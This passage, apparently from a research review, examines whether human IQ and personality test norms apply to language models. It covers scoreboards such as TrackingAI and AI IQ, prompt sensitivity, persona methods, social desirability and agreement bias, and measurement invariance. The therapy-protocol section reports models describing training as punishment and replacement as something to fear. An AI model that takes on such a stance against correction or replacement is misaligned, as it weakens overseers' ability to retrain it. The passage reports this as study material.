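The same weakness appeared much milder on a different test with different norms. In *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, Sherif Abdelkarim of the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues gave 18 models a self-scoring IQ suite published in 1996. The suite has 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual problems. Petrova (2026) reports the results in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*.

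Estimated IQs ranged from 89 to 110 for the smallest models, which had about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and from 111 to 131 for the largest. The best models reached about 125 on text questions and about 103 on visual ones. An IQ of 103 is at the 58th percentile, whereas most of the 2024 models in the WAIS-IV study were below the 1st percentile in perceptual reasoning. The two studies used different items, norms and sets of models, so neither percentile is a general measure of models' visual reasoning.

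The visual average also does not show that every model scored zero on counting shapes hidden inside a larger figure. No model scored above 20% on finding the missing number in a pattern. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly but only 53% of the numerical ones.

Abdelkarim and colleagues also tested the three modes of Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, which used the same underlying model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode did best, with an estimated IQ of up to 132, followed by the precise mode and then the balanced mode. Petrova reports the suggestion that asking for both precision and creativity interferes with reasoning, but this comparison can't establish that because the instructions may have differed in other ways too. The results do show that the same model can receive different IQ estimates on the same test when its instructions change.

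A small model improved on its second attempt after a large model criticised its first answers, but a large model did worse after criticism from a small one. People in a norm sample take the test alone, so the norms don't apply to an answer that several models produced together.

Another problem is that the suite's norms were nearly three decades old, so at best they show how a recent model compares with people of the 1990s.

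A test of a single ability avoids averaging uneven parts. Klein and Kovacs (2024), in *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, used a vocabulary test in which each question depends on the previous answers. Both chatbots outperformed about 95% of people and scored above native speakers with doctorates. But when the test repeated an item in a later session, the chatbots changed their answer 42% of the time, so a model can have a high average score even when its individual answers are unstable.

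### TrackingAI: public and private puzzles

Most AI IQ scores that circulate online come from scoreboards. TrackingAI, a website run by Maxim Lott, gives models an online test of 35 pattern puzzles from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 got 25 right, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*.

The Mensa puzzles are public, so they, or discussions of their answers, may be in a model's training data. A person who had studied the answers would also get a misleading IQ score, because the norms apply only to people who haven't seen the questions. To check whether models were relying on memorised answers, Lott wrote new questions and kept them offline. The o1 model still did better than its rivals on these, so memorised answers don't fully explain its lead.

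However, scores on the two tests can differ widely. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the private one. On a normal curve, those scores are at the 99th and 86th percentiles. Aigazine's *Grok-4 Expert Mode Scores 136 on AI IQ Tests Beating Top Rivals* reports a smaller gap for that model, with scores of 136 and 126.

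Exposure during training could explain these gaps, but the private questions might also be harder. If the only cause were that the private questions were harder by a fixed amount, the two models should have similar gaps. o3's gap is 20 points and the other model's is 10, which suggests that o3 gained more from the public test. This evidence is weak because a few questions can move a score by several points on a test this short.

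The private test has a stated human average of 100, but finding out what average people score requires giving them the questions. Keeping the questions secret protects them from appearing in training data, but it also makes it harder to test the hundreds of people that a sound norm would require.

By April 2026, TrackingAI listed GPT-5.4 Pro at 150 on the public test. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* described this as higher than 99.96% of all humans, the percentage a normal curve gives for an IQ of 150. But the test's 35 questions are too few to reliably distinguish one person in a hundred from one in two thousand, and the people whose scores set its norms are not a representative sample of humanity. A model's score is also steadier than a person's because TrackingAI averages the model's recent attempts, while a person's score comes from a single sitting.

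Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026) shows a large rise in scores when models work from images, from 63 for GPT-4o to 145 for GPT-5.4 Pro a year later. Exposure to public puzzles could explain some of that rise, but not the improvement on the newly written visual problems in the Google study.

### AI IQ: IQ units without a norm sample

AI IQ, a website by the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, doesn't give models an intelligence test at all. It converts their scores on 12 AI benchmarks into estimated IQs. VentureBeat described the method in May 2026. The benchmarks fall into four areas:

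- Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of visual pattern puzzles.
- Mathematics: two parts of FrontierMath, AIME and ProofBench.
- Programming: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified and SciCode.
- Academic knowledge: Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and GPQA Diamond.

Shea converts each benchmark's raw score into an IQ using what the site calls "hand-calibrated difficulty curves". A model's overall IQ is the plain average of its four area scores. Shea caps the IQ a model can earn from benchmarks that are easy or likely to appear in training data. A model needs results in at least two areas, and missing results lower its score.

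In May 2026 the site AI IQ put GPT-5.5's IQ at about 136. A person with that IQ would outscore about 99% of the population, but AI IQ has no sample of people who took its 12 benchmarks, so its 136 can't be read that way. Such a sample would also be awkward to use, because nearly all adults would score zero on FrontierMath's research-level problems, and a model with a handful of correct answers would already be above the 99th percentile. The site's curves assign such results lower IQs than that percentile would imply, based on Shea's judgment.

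Even if each area score were an IQ, their plain average would not be one. If the four scores correlated at 0.5 with one another in people, their average would have a standard deviation of about 12, not 15, so an average of 136 would correspond to an IQ of about 145. The second WAIS-IV table makes this correction, but AI IQ has no human data from which to calculate it.

IQ points from different methods have little in common, even when the methods score the same model. AI IQ puts GPT-4 Turbo at about 75, which would be the 5th percentile for a person. On the WAIS-IV, the same model scored 136 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 50 for perceptual reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 131 on AI IQ and 141 on TrackingAI. Among people, about one in 50 would score 131 or higher, and about one in 320 would score 141 or higher.

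Several of the 12 benchmarks have also lost much of their value for comparing the best models:

- OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 back in December 2024, according to a statement by the benchmark's creator, François Chollet, that Willison (2024) reproduces. On ARC-AGI-2, the top verified score was about 92% by August 2026, according to Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026).
- GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated, as QbitAI (September 2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*
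- OpenAI said in February 2026, three months before AI IQ attracted wide attention, that SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful. Models had seen some of its problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI (September 2026) in *SWE-bench Verified*.

Shea can replace a saturated benchmark or redraw its curve, but either change can alter the scores of models that haven't changed. Green Flag Digital reports that Grok 4.6 got 67.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.11% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. Its "abstract reasoning IQ" would depend heavily on which benchmark the site used.

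Supporters of AI IQ mostly argue that it is easy to read. One commentator told followers that progress was much clearer on the site's charts than in "another giant leaderboard table". VentureBeat accepts that the method is partly opaque, but considers it better for business buyers than comparing dozens of tables from companies that choose which results to publish. According to Techstrong.ai's *AI Benchmarking Site Maps LLMs on a Human IQ Scale*, the site calls its scale "an intuitive frame of reference, not a claim of equivalence".

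Critics object that a single number hides how uneven models are, and that Shea hasn't published the exact conversions or the data behind them. The first objection applies to any overall score, and a buyer who wants a rough ranking may accept the loss of detail. The failure to publish is harder to excuse, since the conversions determine every score on the site. Neither objection weakens the case for a simple summary of benchmark results, but the summary doesn't need to be in IQ units. An index from 0 to 100 would be just as easy to read, and it wouldn't imply that anyone had compared the models with people.

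## What counts as one test taker when results change with the prompt

A norm table places one test taker among others, but with a language model, unlike a person, it isn't obvious what the test taker is. The score could belong to the weights (the numbers fixed by training), a configuration of the model, a persona the prompt tells it to adopt, or a single run. The choice matters because these can lead to different scores. Bing Chat's three modes received different IQ estimates even though they used the same underlying model, and differences are often much larger on personality and clinical questionnaires.

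### One individual or a population

Ye and colleagues describe three ways in which researchers treat a model, and each supports different conclusions.

- **One individual.** Researchers test the model in its default settings and compare its score with those of other models or people. Ordinary norming needs this treatment.
- **A population of personas.** Researchers write many role descriptions, test the model under each, and analyse the results as if they came from many people. This can show how consistently a model plays roles and how far prompts can steer it, but it doesn't give the model itself a position.
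- **One individual under permuted prompts.** Researchers reword the instructions or reorder the answer options without asking for a persona. This can show how stable the model's score is and whether the test suits models at all.

If a model's extraversion score changes a lot between prompts, a researcher who treats the model as a population can interpret the change as useful variety, while one who treats the model as an individual can interpret the same change as measurement error.

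### How much of a score belongs to the model

Generalizability theory, a branch of test theory, divides the variation in scores according to its sources. Suppose researchers give several models the same set of prompts and run each prompt several times. The score of model m under prompt p in run r is then

X(m,p,r) = μ + M(m) + P(p) + MP(m,p) + E(m,p,r)

Here μ is the overall average, and M is the difference between a model's average and μ. P is the effect a prompt has on all models alike. MP, the interaction, is the additional effect a prompt has on a particular model. E is the residual, which is mostly randomness between runs. If these effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance.

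A model has a position among other models only if the variance of M is large compared with those of MP and E. P doesn't affect the ranking, provided that every model gets the same prompts. With n prompts and k runs of each, the share of the variance that reflects real differences between models is

G = var(M) / (var(M) + var(MP)/n + var(E)/(nk))

For human norms, the denominator in the calculation also needs var(P)/n, because a wording that raises every model's score by one standard deviation moves them all up the human scale, even though their order stays the same. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models as raters, draws the same distinction between relative error, which changes the order, and absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect all scores equally.

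Suppose a model's average score across many wordings is z = 0.2 on human norms, the 58th percentile, and its scores under individual wordings have a standard deviation of 0.8. The range within one standard deviation of the average runs from z = −0.6 to z = 1, or from the 27th to the 84th percentile, and about a third of wordings would give a score outside it. By comparison, a human test with a reliability of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.32 on the same z scale.

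A standard deviation of 0.8 is a variance of 0.64. Suppose that 0.20 of this comes from P, 0.40 from MP and 0.04 from E, and that the models' own averages have a variance of 0.25. Different designs then give these results:

| Design | Model's share, for ranking models | Model's share, for human norms | Smallest detectable difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 36% | 28% | 1.8 SD |
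| One prompt, ten runs | 38% | 29% | 1.8 SD |
| Ten prompts, one run each | 85% | 80% | 0.6 SD |

The last column is 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance), a formula from *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026). Differences smaller than this value could easily come from the choice of prompts and random variation between runs.

When the model's share is below half, most of the variation in the ranking comes from prompts and runs, so saying that a model has a position makes little sense. Test developers usually want a much higher share. In this example, repeating one prompt ten times hardly helps, because it averages out only the smallest source of error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* also points out that agreement between runs generalises only to the one prompt and model tested.

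To count a model as one test taker, differences between models must account for a large share of the variation in scores, but a large share is not enough. In a comparison of 56 models, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes most of the differences between models to response bias rather than personality traits.

### Changes of wording and answer format

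Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave the same 300-item questionnaire to ChatGPT and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, using each of three prompts from earlier studies. The questionnaire measures the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). One prompt listed lettered answer options, one listed numbered options, and one asked for a number from 1 to 5. The researchers set the temperature close to zero, so randomness between runs contributed very little to differences in scores.

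| Model | Extraversion, lettered options | Extraversion, numbered options | Extraversion, plain 1-to-5 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.23 | 2.93 | 4.09 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.98 | 2.68 | 4.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.71 | 2.87 | 2.37 |

Changing the prompt changes the order of the models as well as their scores. Llama 2 13B has the lowest extraversion score of the four with numbered options and the highest with the plain rating. This is a model-by-prompt interaction, so subtracting a fixed amount for each prompt can't correct it.

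*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports an average human extraversion score of 3.18, with a standard deviation of 0.90, on a different Big Five questionnaire. By that rough standard, ChatGPT's extraversion score falls at the 94th, 52nd or 21st percentile, depending on the prompt.

Reversing the answer scale also changed the scores. With the plain rating, ChatGPT's extraversion rose from 2.47 to 3.60 when 5 meant "agree" instead of "disagree". Across the two experiments, 29 of 30 comparisons of ChatGPT's scores showed statistically significant differences, as did 19 to 26 of the 30 for each Llama model.

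The prompts that Gupta and colleagues compared arguably differ in more than wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they keep the task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring the same. By that rule, Gupta and colleagues compared three forms of a test, and there is no reason to expect two forms to share norms without evidence. This is a reasonable defense of the questionnaires, but the earlier studies each used a single prompt, so their scores still aren't comparable with one another.

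Newer work has found similar problems. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of measuring the Big Five in three models and found that questionnaires were the most sensitive to rewritten prompts. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) looked at the order of answer options in an American election survey. Reversing the options on a question about attention to politics lowered the share of people choosing the first category by about 4.4 percentage points. Among models, the effect varied in both size and direction.

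Scores look much more stable when a single prompt is repeated. *Effects of personality steering* gave GPT-5 a Big Five questionnaire 20 times, and the standard deviations of the model's trait scores were between 0.16 and 0.37, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 among people. A researcher who tried only one prompt could easily mistake this repeatability for a stable personality.

### 1,250 profiles from one model

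The most favourable evidence on reliability comes from persona prompts. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. They combined 50 short biographies, including one of a person who blogs about saltwater aquariums and is allergic to peanuts, with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. This made 1,250 response profiles. Under every profile, each model answered two Big Five questionnaires and 11 related tests. These had 419 items in total, so each model gave 523,750 responses. The model saw each item separately, so earlier items couldn't influence later answers.

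Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that personality measurements are reliable and valid for some models "under specific prompting configurations". The larger models trained to follow instructions did best. For Flan-PaLM 62B, reliability coefficients averaged in the middle to high 0.90s. For PaLM 62B, which lacked that training, Cronbach's alpha, one of those coefficients, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. The average correlation between matching traits on the two Big Five questionnaires was 0.90 for GPT-4o, 0.28 for Mistral 7B Instruct, and close to zero for all the models without instruction training.

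Alpha measures whether the items of a scale rise and fall together across test takers. Here the "test takers" were 1,250 prompts given to one model. A high alpha therefore means that a prompt that raised the answer to one extraversion item also tended to raise the answers to the others. It doesn't mean that the model's extraversion stayed the same. If a model answered identically under all 1,250 prompts, alpha couldn't be calculated. For one model, the researchers had to remove two items because the answers to them never changed.

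These results are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues, because a model's answers can be consistent with one another within each prompt and still differ greatly between prompts. They compare the persona method to asking one person to play many people and then using the results to declare the test reliable. This is a strong objection to giving the model a percentile, but a much weaker one to measuring how well the model plays roles.

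Researchers also use persona populations as stand-ins for human samples. For instance, De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, collected 2,500 persona questionnaires from each of nine models for a life satisfaction scale, and another 2,500 from each for a depression scale. They describe their method as a tool for auditing and exploration, not a measure validated on people.

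Populations of prompted personas would make poor norm samples, because their members differ too little and mostly in ways the researcher wrote into the prompt. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), 82.5% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers was between personas and 17.5% between repeated calls. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 31 models answer as 30 real survey respondents, 20 times each. On the item "I don't like changes", the personas' average answers had a standard deviation of 0.55 points, versus 0.83 among the real people. If the two groups had the same mean, a person at the 84th percentile of the human sample would be at about the 93rd percentile of the personas.

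### Questionnaires that a model can recognise

A model's answers can also depend on how many items it sees at once. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, starting a new session for each batch. When batches grew from one item to 20, GPT-4 scored higher on extraversion, conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move a test taker from the 50th percentile to the 88th.

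This is social desirability bias, a tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell from five items that they were part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five items together. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference, but reversing the meaning of every item cut the shift by about half.

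The shift between one item and ten varied widely by model: 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Two models that score alike when given one item at a time could therefore score far apart when given ten. Internal consistency did not reveal this problem, because alpha stayed above 0.8 for each trait throughout.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) extended the experiment to four health questionnaires. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 answered as a random member of the public, 100 times with each item alone and 100 times with all items together. Scores moved significantly in the desirable direction in 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire. On the anxiety questionnaire, for example, GPT-4o mini's average fell from 15.8 to 7.7 out of 21. The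 models date from 2024, so the study doesn't show how current models behave.

The means and standard deviations that O'Malley reports are enough to work out how much of the variation came from each source:

| Questionnaire | Model | Format | Model-by-format interaction | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 3% | 77% | 8% | 12% |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 3% | 61% | 16% | 20% |
| Lifestyle (FANTASTIC) | 4% | 71% | 2% | 23% |
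| Alcohol use (AUDIT) | 66% | 2% | 9% | 24% |

On the first three questionnaires, the choice of model matters far less than the format. On the alcohol questionnaire, the two o1 models reported much heavier drinking than the two GPT-4o models in both formats, so the two families do differ there. These shares come from four models from one company and two formats chosen to contrast, and they would change with a different selection. They still show that stability on one test does not guarantee stability on another.

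O'Malley cautions that the longer prompt may change answers for reasons other than recognition, for example by encouraging a more clinical style. He also declines to test the difference between the models and published human norms, because 100 trials of one model are not a sample from a comparable population.

Models can also keep the same rank order when given different personas. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) used questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which links attitudes and intentions to particular actions. The intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistently models rank across conditions, was at least 0.85 for all 16 combinations of task and construct. Prompt sensitivity is therefore worth measuring for each test, but it doesn't justify dismissing every self-report.

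### Clinical scores in a therapy conversation

The conversation around a questionnaire can affect scores as much as its format. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) developed PsAIch, a protocol that addresses a model as a psychotherapy client and then gives it clinical questionnaires. Their experiments with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini covered 525 sessions. Anxiety scores reached the range considered moderate or severe in humans in 80% of sessions when the "therapist" took a warm approach, in 96% with a cognitive therapy approach, and in none when the therapist was neutral or set firm boundaries.

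The format affected the models differently. ChatGPT in its extended thinking mode scored 12 out of 21 for anxiety when it received one item at a time and 0 when it received the whole questionnaire. On a worry questionnaire, it went from the highest possible score to the lowest. Gemini 3.0 Pro's anxiety score rose from 15 to 19 with the same change. Anthropic's Claude repeatedly declined to answer as a client, so it has no comparable score. A norm sample of models could therefore have a non-response problem, much as a human sample can.

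Khadangi and colleagues say that the scores don't establish diagnoses or traits, but they argue that some recurring themes in the models' accounts were stable. These accounts described training as punishment and replacement as something to fear. Removing the conversation history had little effect on how often these themes appeared. But stable themes in a model's accounts don't give it a fixed place on an anxiety scale.

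Specifying a persona in detail makes scores much steadier. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models repeatedly answered an eating disorder questionnaire as fixed patient personas. For five of the six, the standard deviation between conversations averaged 2–4% of the mean score, and 30% of combinations of item and condition produced the same answer in all 50 runs. Without a persona, the models' scores covered nearly the whole scale, so the stable test taker in this study is a particular model playing a particular patient.

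Even a fixed persona can drift within a conversation. Scores rose in four of five models over nine exchanges on neutral topics. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that in another set of personas, self-reports hardly changed between the sixth and eighteenth turns, but observers' ratings of the most intense personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format. A persona's questionnaire score can therefore stay steady while its behavior changes.

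### Thinking levels on an ability test

Choosing a configuration is easier for ability tests than for personality tests because ability tests have correct answers. On a reasoning test, researchers can look for the configuration that gets the most answers right and report its score as the model's best performance, or they can test the configuration that people will use. Nobody can say which of Gupta and colleagues' three prompts measures ChatGPT's true extraversion, because there are no correct answers to check the results against.

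The Grounded Integration Measure (GIM), a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems from Meta, treats the same model at different thinking levels as separate test takers. The thinking level controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) estimated an IRT ability for each of 53 test takers. One was a group of people working with AI tools, and the other 52 were combinations of a model and a thinking level. Eleven models accounted for 35 of these combinations.

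The scale is in logits, the units of θ in the IRT formula. The leaderboard covers about 3 logits, and several models gain 0.6 to 0.9 from their lowest thinking level to their highest. Claude 4.6 Opus gains 0.92, which would raise an expected score of 50% to about 72% on an item with a discrimination of 1. Gemma 4 31B scored −0.85 with thinking off and +0.17 at a medium level, so its rank depends on the thinking level.

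More thinking doesn't always raise a model's score. GPT 5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 logits from the last increase in thinking level, which is well within the margin of error. Because gains differ between models, two models can swap ranks when both move to a higher level.

A single run of a configuration, by contrast, is fairly precise. Estimates from separate runs typically differed from the average by about 0.05 logits, and by about 0.30 at most. Patel and colleagues still recommend several runs for close comparisons, because the largest deviations are as big as the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard.

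GIM uses standardized prompts, so these results don't show how much wording matters on an ability test. The effect isn't always large. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which uses models as measuring instruments, differences among three families of prompts accounted for little of the variance compared with other sources, even counting their interaction with the model.

### Fixed rules, several prompts or normed configurations

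Examiners keep testing conditions the same for everyone who takes a human test. Researchers could do the same for models by specifying the prompt, the number of items shown at once, the settings and the exact model version. The version matters because an update can change the answers to an identical prompt, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out. Ye and colleagues also call for standard protocols because scores from different studies aren't comparable without them.

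Fixed rules make a score repeatable, but the score might not hold under other reasonable rules. ChatGPT would have scored near the top of the human range for extraversion under a standard that used lettered options, but in the middle under one that used numbered options. Human norms offer some guidance on which rules to choose, because the model should take the test the same way the norm sample did. For most questionnaires that means showing all the items together, which is also the format models recognise most easily.

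Another option is to test each model with many prompts and report the distribution. In the earlier example, a researcher would report an average at the 58th percentile, with about two thirds of wordings between the 27th and the 84th. The researcher has to average the scores before converting them to percentiles. With ten wordings, the standard error of the average is about 0.25, which corresponds to a range from the 48th to the 67th percentile. More wordings would narrow that range but not the range from the 27th to the 84th, because the latter describes how much the model's answers vary.

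*Hidden Measurement Error* adds that averaging over wordings and runs can't remove the effects of choices such as the temperature or scoring method. Researchers should either average over these choices too or report how much the results depend on them.

Researchers who report a distribution of scores across prompts also have to define a population of prompts, as well as a population of test takers. Three prompts from published papers, 30 invented paraphrases and a sample of real users' conversations would probably give different averages and spreads. Real conversations are the best choice for a claim about how a model behaves in use, although companies hold most of that data.

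Norming configurations avoids some of this difficulty. It suits thinking levels, because each model has only a few and a user has to choose one anyway, but it works much less well for wordings, which are unlimited in number. It also gives more weight to models with many settings. In GIM, 11 models supply about two thirds of the configurations, and several settings of one model provide less information about models in general than the same number of different models would.

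A more radical approach is to measure the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of its answers. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation* also tested a measure of this kind and found that it varied less between prompts than any of the other methods. The measure requires access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give to outsiders. It also rules out human norms, because no person has a score on it.

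### Treating the range as the result

Some researchers reject the premise that a model should have one profile. Ye and colleagues connect this disagreement to what people want from models. Those who want consistent behaviour treat persona prompts as attacks that a well-trained model should resist. Supporters of pluralistic alignment, who want a model to be able to represent many people's values and perspectives, see the ability to adopt different profiles as a strength.

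Serapio-García and colleagues measured how well prompts can shift a model's personality scores. Their prompts asked for nine levels of each Big Five trait, using 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". In 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested levels had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the questionnaire scores. The researchers also measured the distance between a model's typical scores at the lowest and highest levels, which can be at most 4 points on a five-point scale. Only the larger models could clearly separate the two extremes.

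For a company that wants a model to play varied characters, this range is more useful than a default score. But it doesn't measure how stable the default is, because a model may have a wide range and a stable default, or a narrow range and an unstable one. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that default and prompted values depend on partly different components inside a model. Existing human norms can't convert the range into a percentile, because they record one profile per person, not how many profiles each person could imitate.

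## Whether a human test measures the same thing in a language model

Human norms apply to a language model only if the test measures the same construct in the model as in people, a condition called construct equivalence. Without it, the model's percentile is meaningless, even if the model gives the same answers under every prompt. Researchers check for construct equivalence by testing measurement invariance, which holds when test-takers with the same level of the construct have the same expected answer to each item, regardless of group.

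### Three levels of invariance

A common model of questionnaire answers is

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer to an item, and η (eta) is the test taker's level of the construct, such as extraversion. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the expected answer rises when η rises by one unit. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the answer. Psychologists distinguish levels of invariance by how much of this equation is the same in both groups.

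| Level | What must be the same | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which construct | The general structure |
| Metric | Structure and loadings (λ) | How the construct relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Structure, loadings and intercepts (τ) | Levels of the construct |

Using human norms for a model compares levels, so it needs scalar invariance. Suppose a model and a person have the same η. Their expected answers to an item then differ by

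(τ for models − τ for people) + (λ for models − λ for people) × η

In a norm table, the average of these differences across the scale appears as a difference in the trait, η. If the loadings are equal, the differences no longer vary with η, but unequal intercepts could still make every model's score too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the intercepts are equal too, the difference is zero at every level of η.

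Most questionnaire answers are given on a scale with steps, such as 1 to 5. For these, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) calls for threshold invariance, which means that test takers in both groups move from one answer to the next at the same levels of the construct. Lin considers configural and metric invariance necessary but not sufficient for comparing averages.

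Cross-cultural psychologists also face this problem, and they use the term "imposed etic" for a concept that researchers take from one culture and apply to another as if it were universal. For example, speaking up at work might mostly reflect extraversion in one country and seniority in another. A questionnaire that asks about it would still give everyone an extraversion score, and researchers couldn't tell from the score alone that this item mostly reflected seniority in the second country. Researchers who move a test between countries can at least assume that people in both have personalities, but it is uncertain whether a language model has one.

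### How a habit of agreeing changes a percentile

Many questionnaires mix forward items, where agreement indicates more of the trait ("I talk a lot"), with reversed items, where agreement indicates less ("I am quiet around strangers"). Researchers flip the answers to the reversed items before averaging.

Suppose an extraversion scale has seven forward and three reversed items, and people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6. A model has the average human level of extraversion but rates its agreement with every statement one point too high. This adds a point to each forward item and, after reverse-scoring, subtracts a point from each reversed item. The model's average score rises by (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4 points, or 0.67 standard deviations, which moves it from the 50th percentile to about the 75th even though its extraversion is average.

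The size and direction of the error depend on the mix of items:

| Forward items | Reversed items | Change in score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +1.0 | 95th |
| 7 | 3 | +0.4 | 75th |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 50th |
| 3 | 7 | −0.4 | 25th |

A balanced scale cancels this error in the total score, but not the social desirability bias that Salecha and colleagues found. A respondent trying to look conscientious agrees with the forward items and disagrees with the reversed ones, just as a conscientious respondent would.

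Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured agreement bias in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. (Some later papers cite the study under the name of Florian Dorner, a co-author.) After flipping the scores on the reversed items, they subtracted the average for those items from the average for the forward items. A respondent who strongly agrees with everything gets 4, and one who answers consistently gets about 0.

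The average bias was close to zero among 1,015,342 people who had taken the same 50-item Big Five questionnaire online, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of people, which is not statistically unusual, but the other two models were clearly outside the normal human range. A bias of 1.5 means each answer is 0.75 points too high. On the scale with seven forward and three reversed items, a bias of that size would move an average test taker to the 69th percentile, while GPT-4's would move them to the 58th.

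### Factor structure in the Big Five and HEXACO

Agreement bias affects the intercepts. Sühr and colleagues also tested whether the items had the same structure in models as in people. This test requires test takers who differ, but without a persona, the models' answers to most items didn't vary at all. They therefore had each model complete the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 as 100 short personas, including a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga every day.

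In human samples, the items form five blocks, one for each trait, and forward and reversed items load with opposite signs. None of the models produced the five blocks, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between forward and reversed items. In confirmatory factor analysis, a more formal test, researchers specify which items belong to which construct, then check how well that structure reproduces the relationships among the answers. The CFI, a common index of fit, should be at least 0.95. The results below are for personas that answered all the items in one conversation.

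| Test taker | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The last human figure comes from a different Big Five questionnaire. Another index, the RMSEA, should be at most 0.06. For all five traits together, it was 0.39 for Llama 2, 0.10 for GPT-3.5, 0.12 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for people.

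People's answers don't reach a CFI of 0.95 either, so poor fit alone doesn't distinguish models from people. GPT-4's answers fit the one-factor structure about as well as people's do. But dividing each trait into three facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion, improves the fit for people and makes it much worse for GPT-4. Adding a factor for the general tendency to agree brings the fit for people to acceptable or nearly acceptable levels, but the calculation found no solution for any of the models. Having only 100 personas for a 60-item questionnaire probably lowered the models' fit somewhat.

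Cronbach's alpha was higher for Llama 2 and GPT-4 than for people. The usual interpretation of alpha assumes that the factor structure fits, so Sühr and colleagues conclude that these high values are not meaningful. Serapio-García and colleagues based their validity evidence on correlations between whole-scale scores, which don't test the structure either.

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) found similar problems with the HEXACO-60, which measures honesty-humility as well as traits close to the Big Five. The study compared 365 people with about 400 responses from each of three OpenAI models, at temperatures between 0 and 1. The factor model's fit to the human data was mediocre, with a CFI of 0.75. GPT-3.5's answers produced correlations above 1, which are impossible, and the analysis of GPT-4's answers never reached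 a solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, so the analysis could not be run.

Peereboom and colleagues then looked for any structure in the answers. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the main factor consisted almost entirely of reversed items from different traits. The direction of an item's wording therefore affected the answers more than its subject did.

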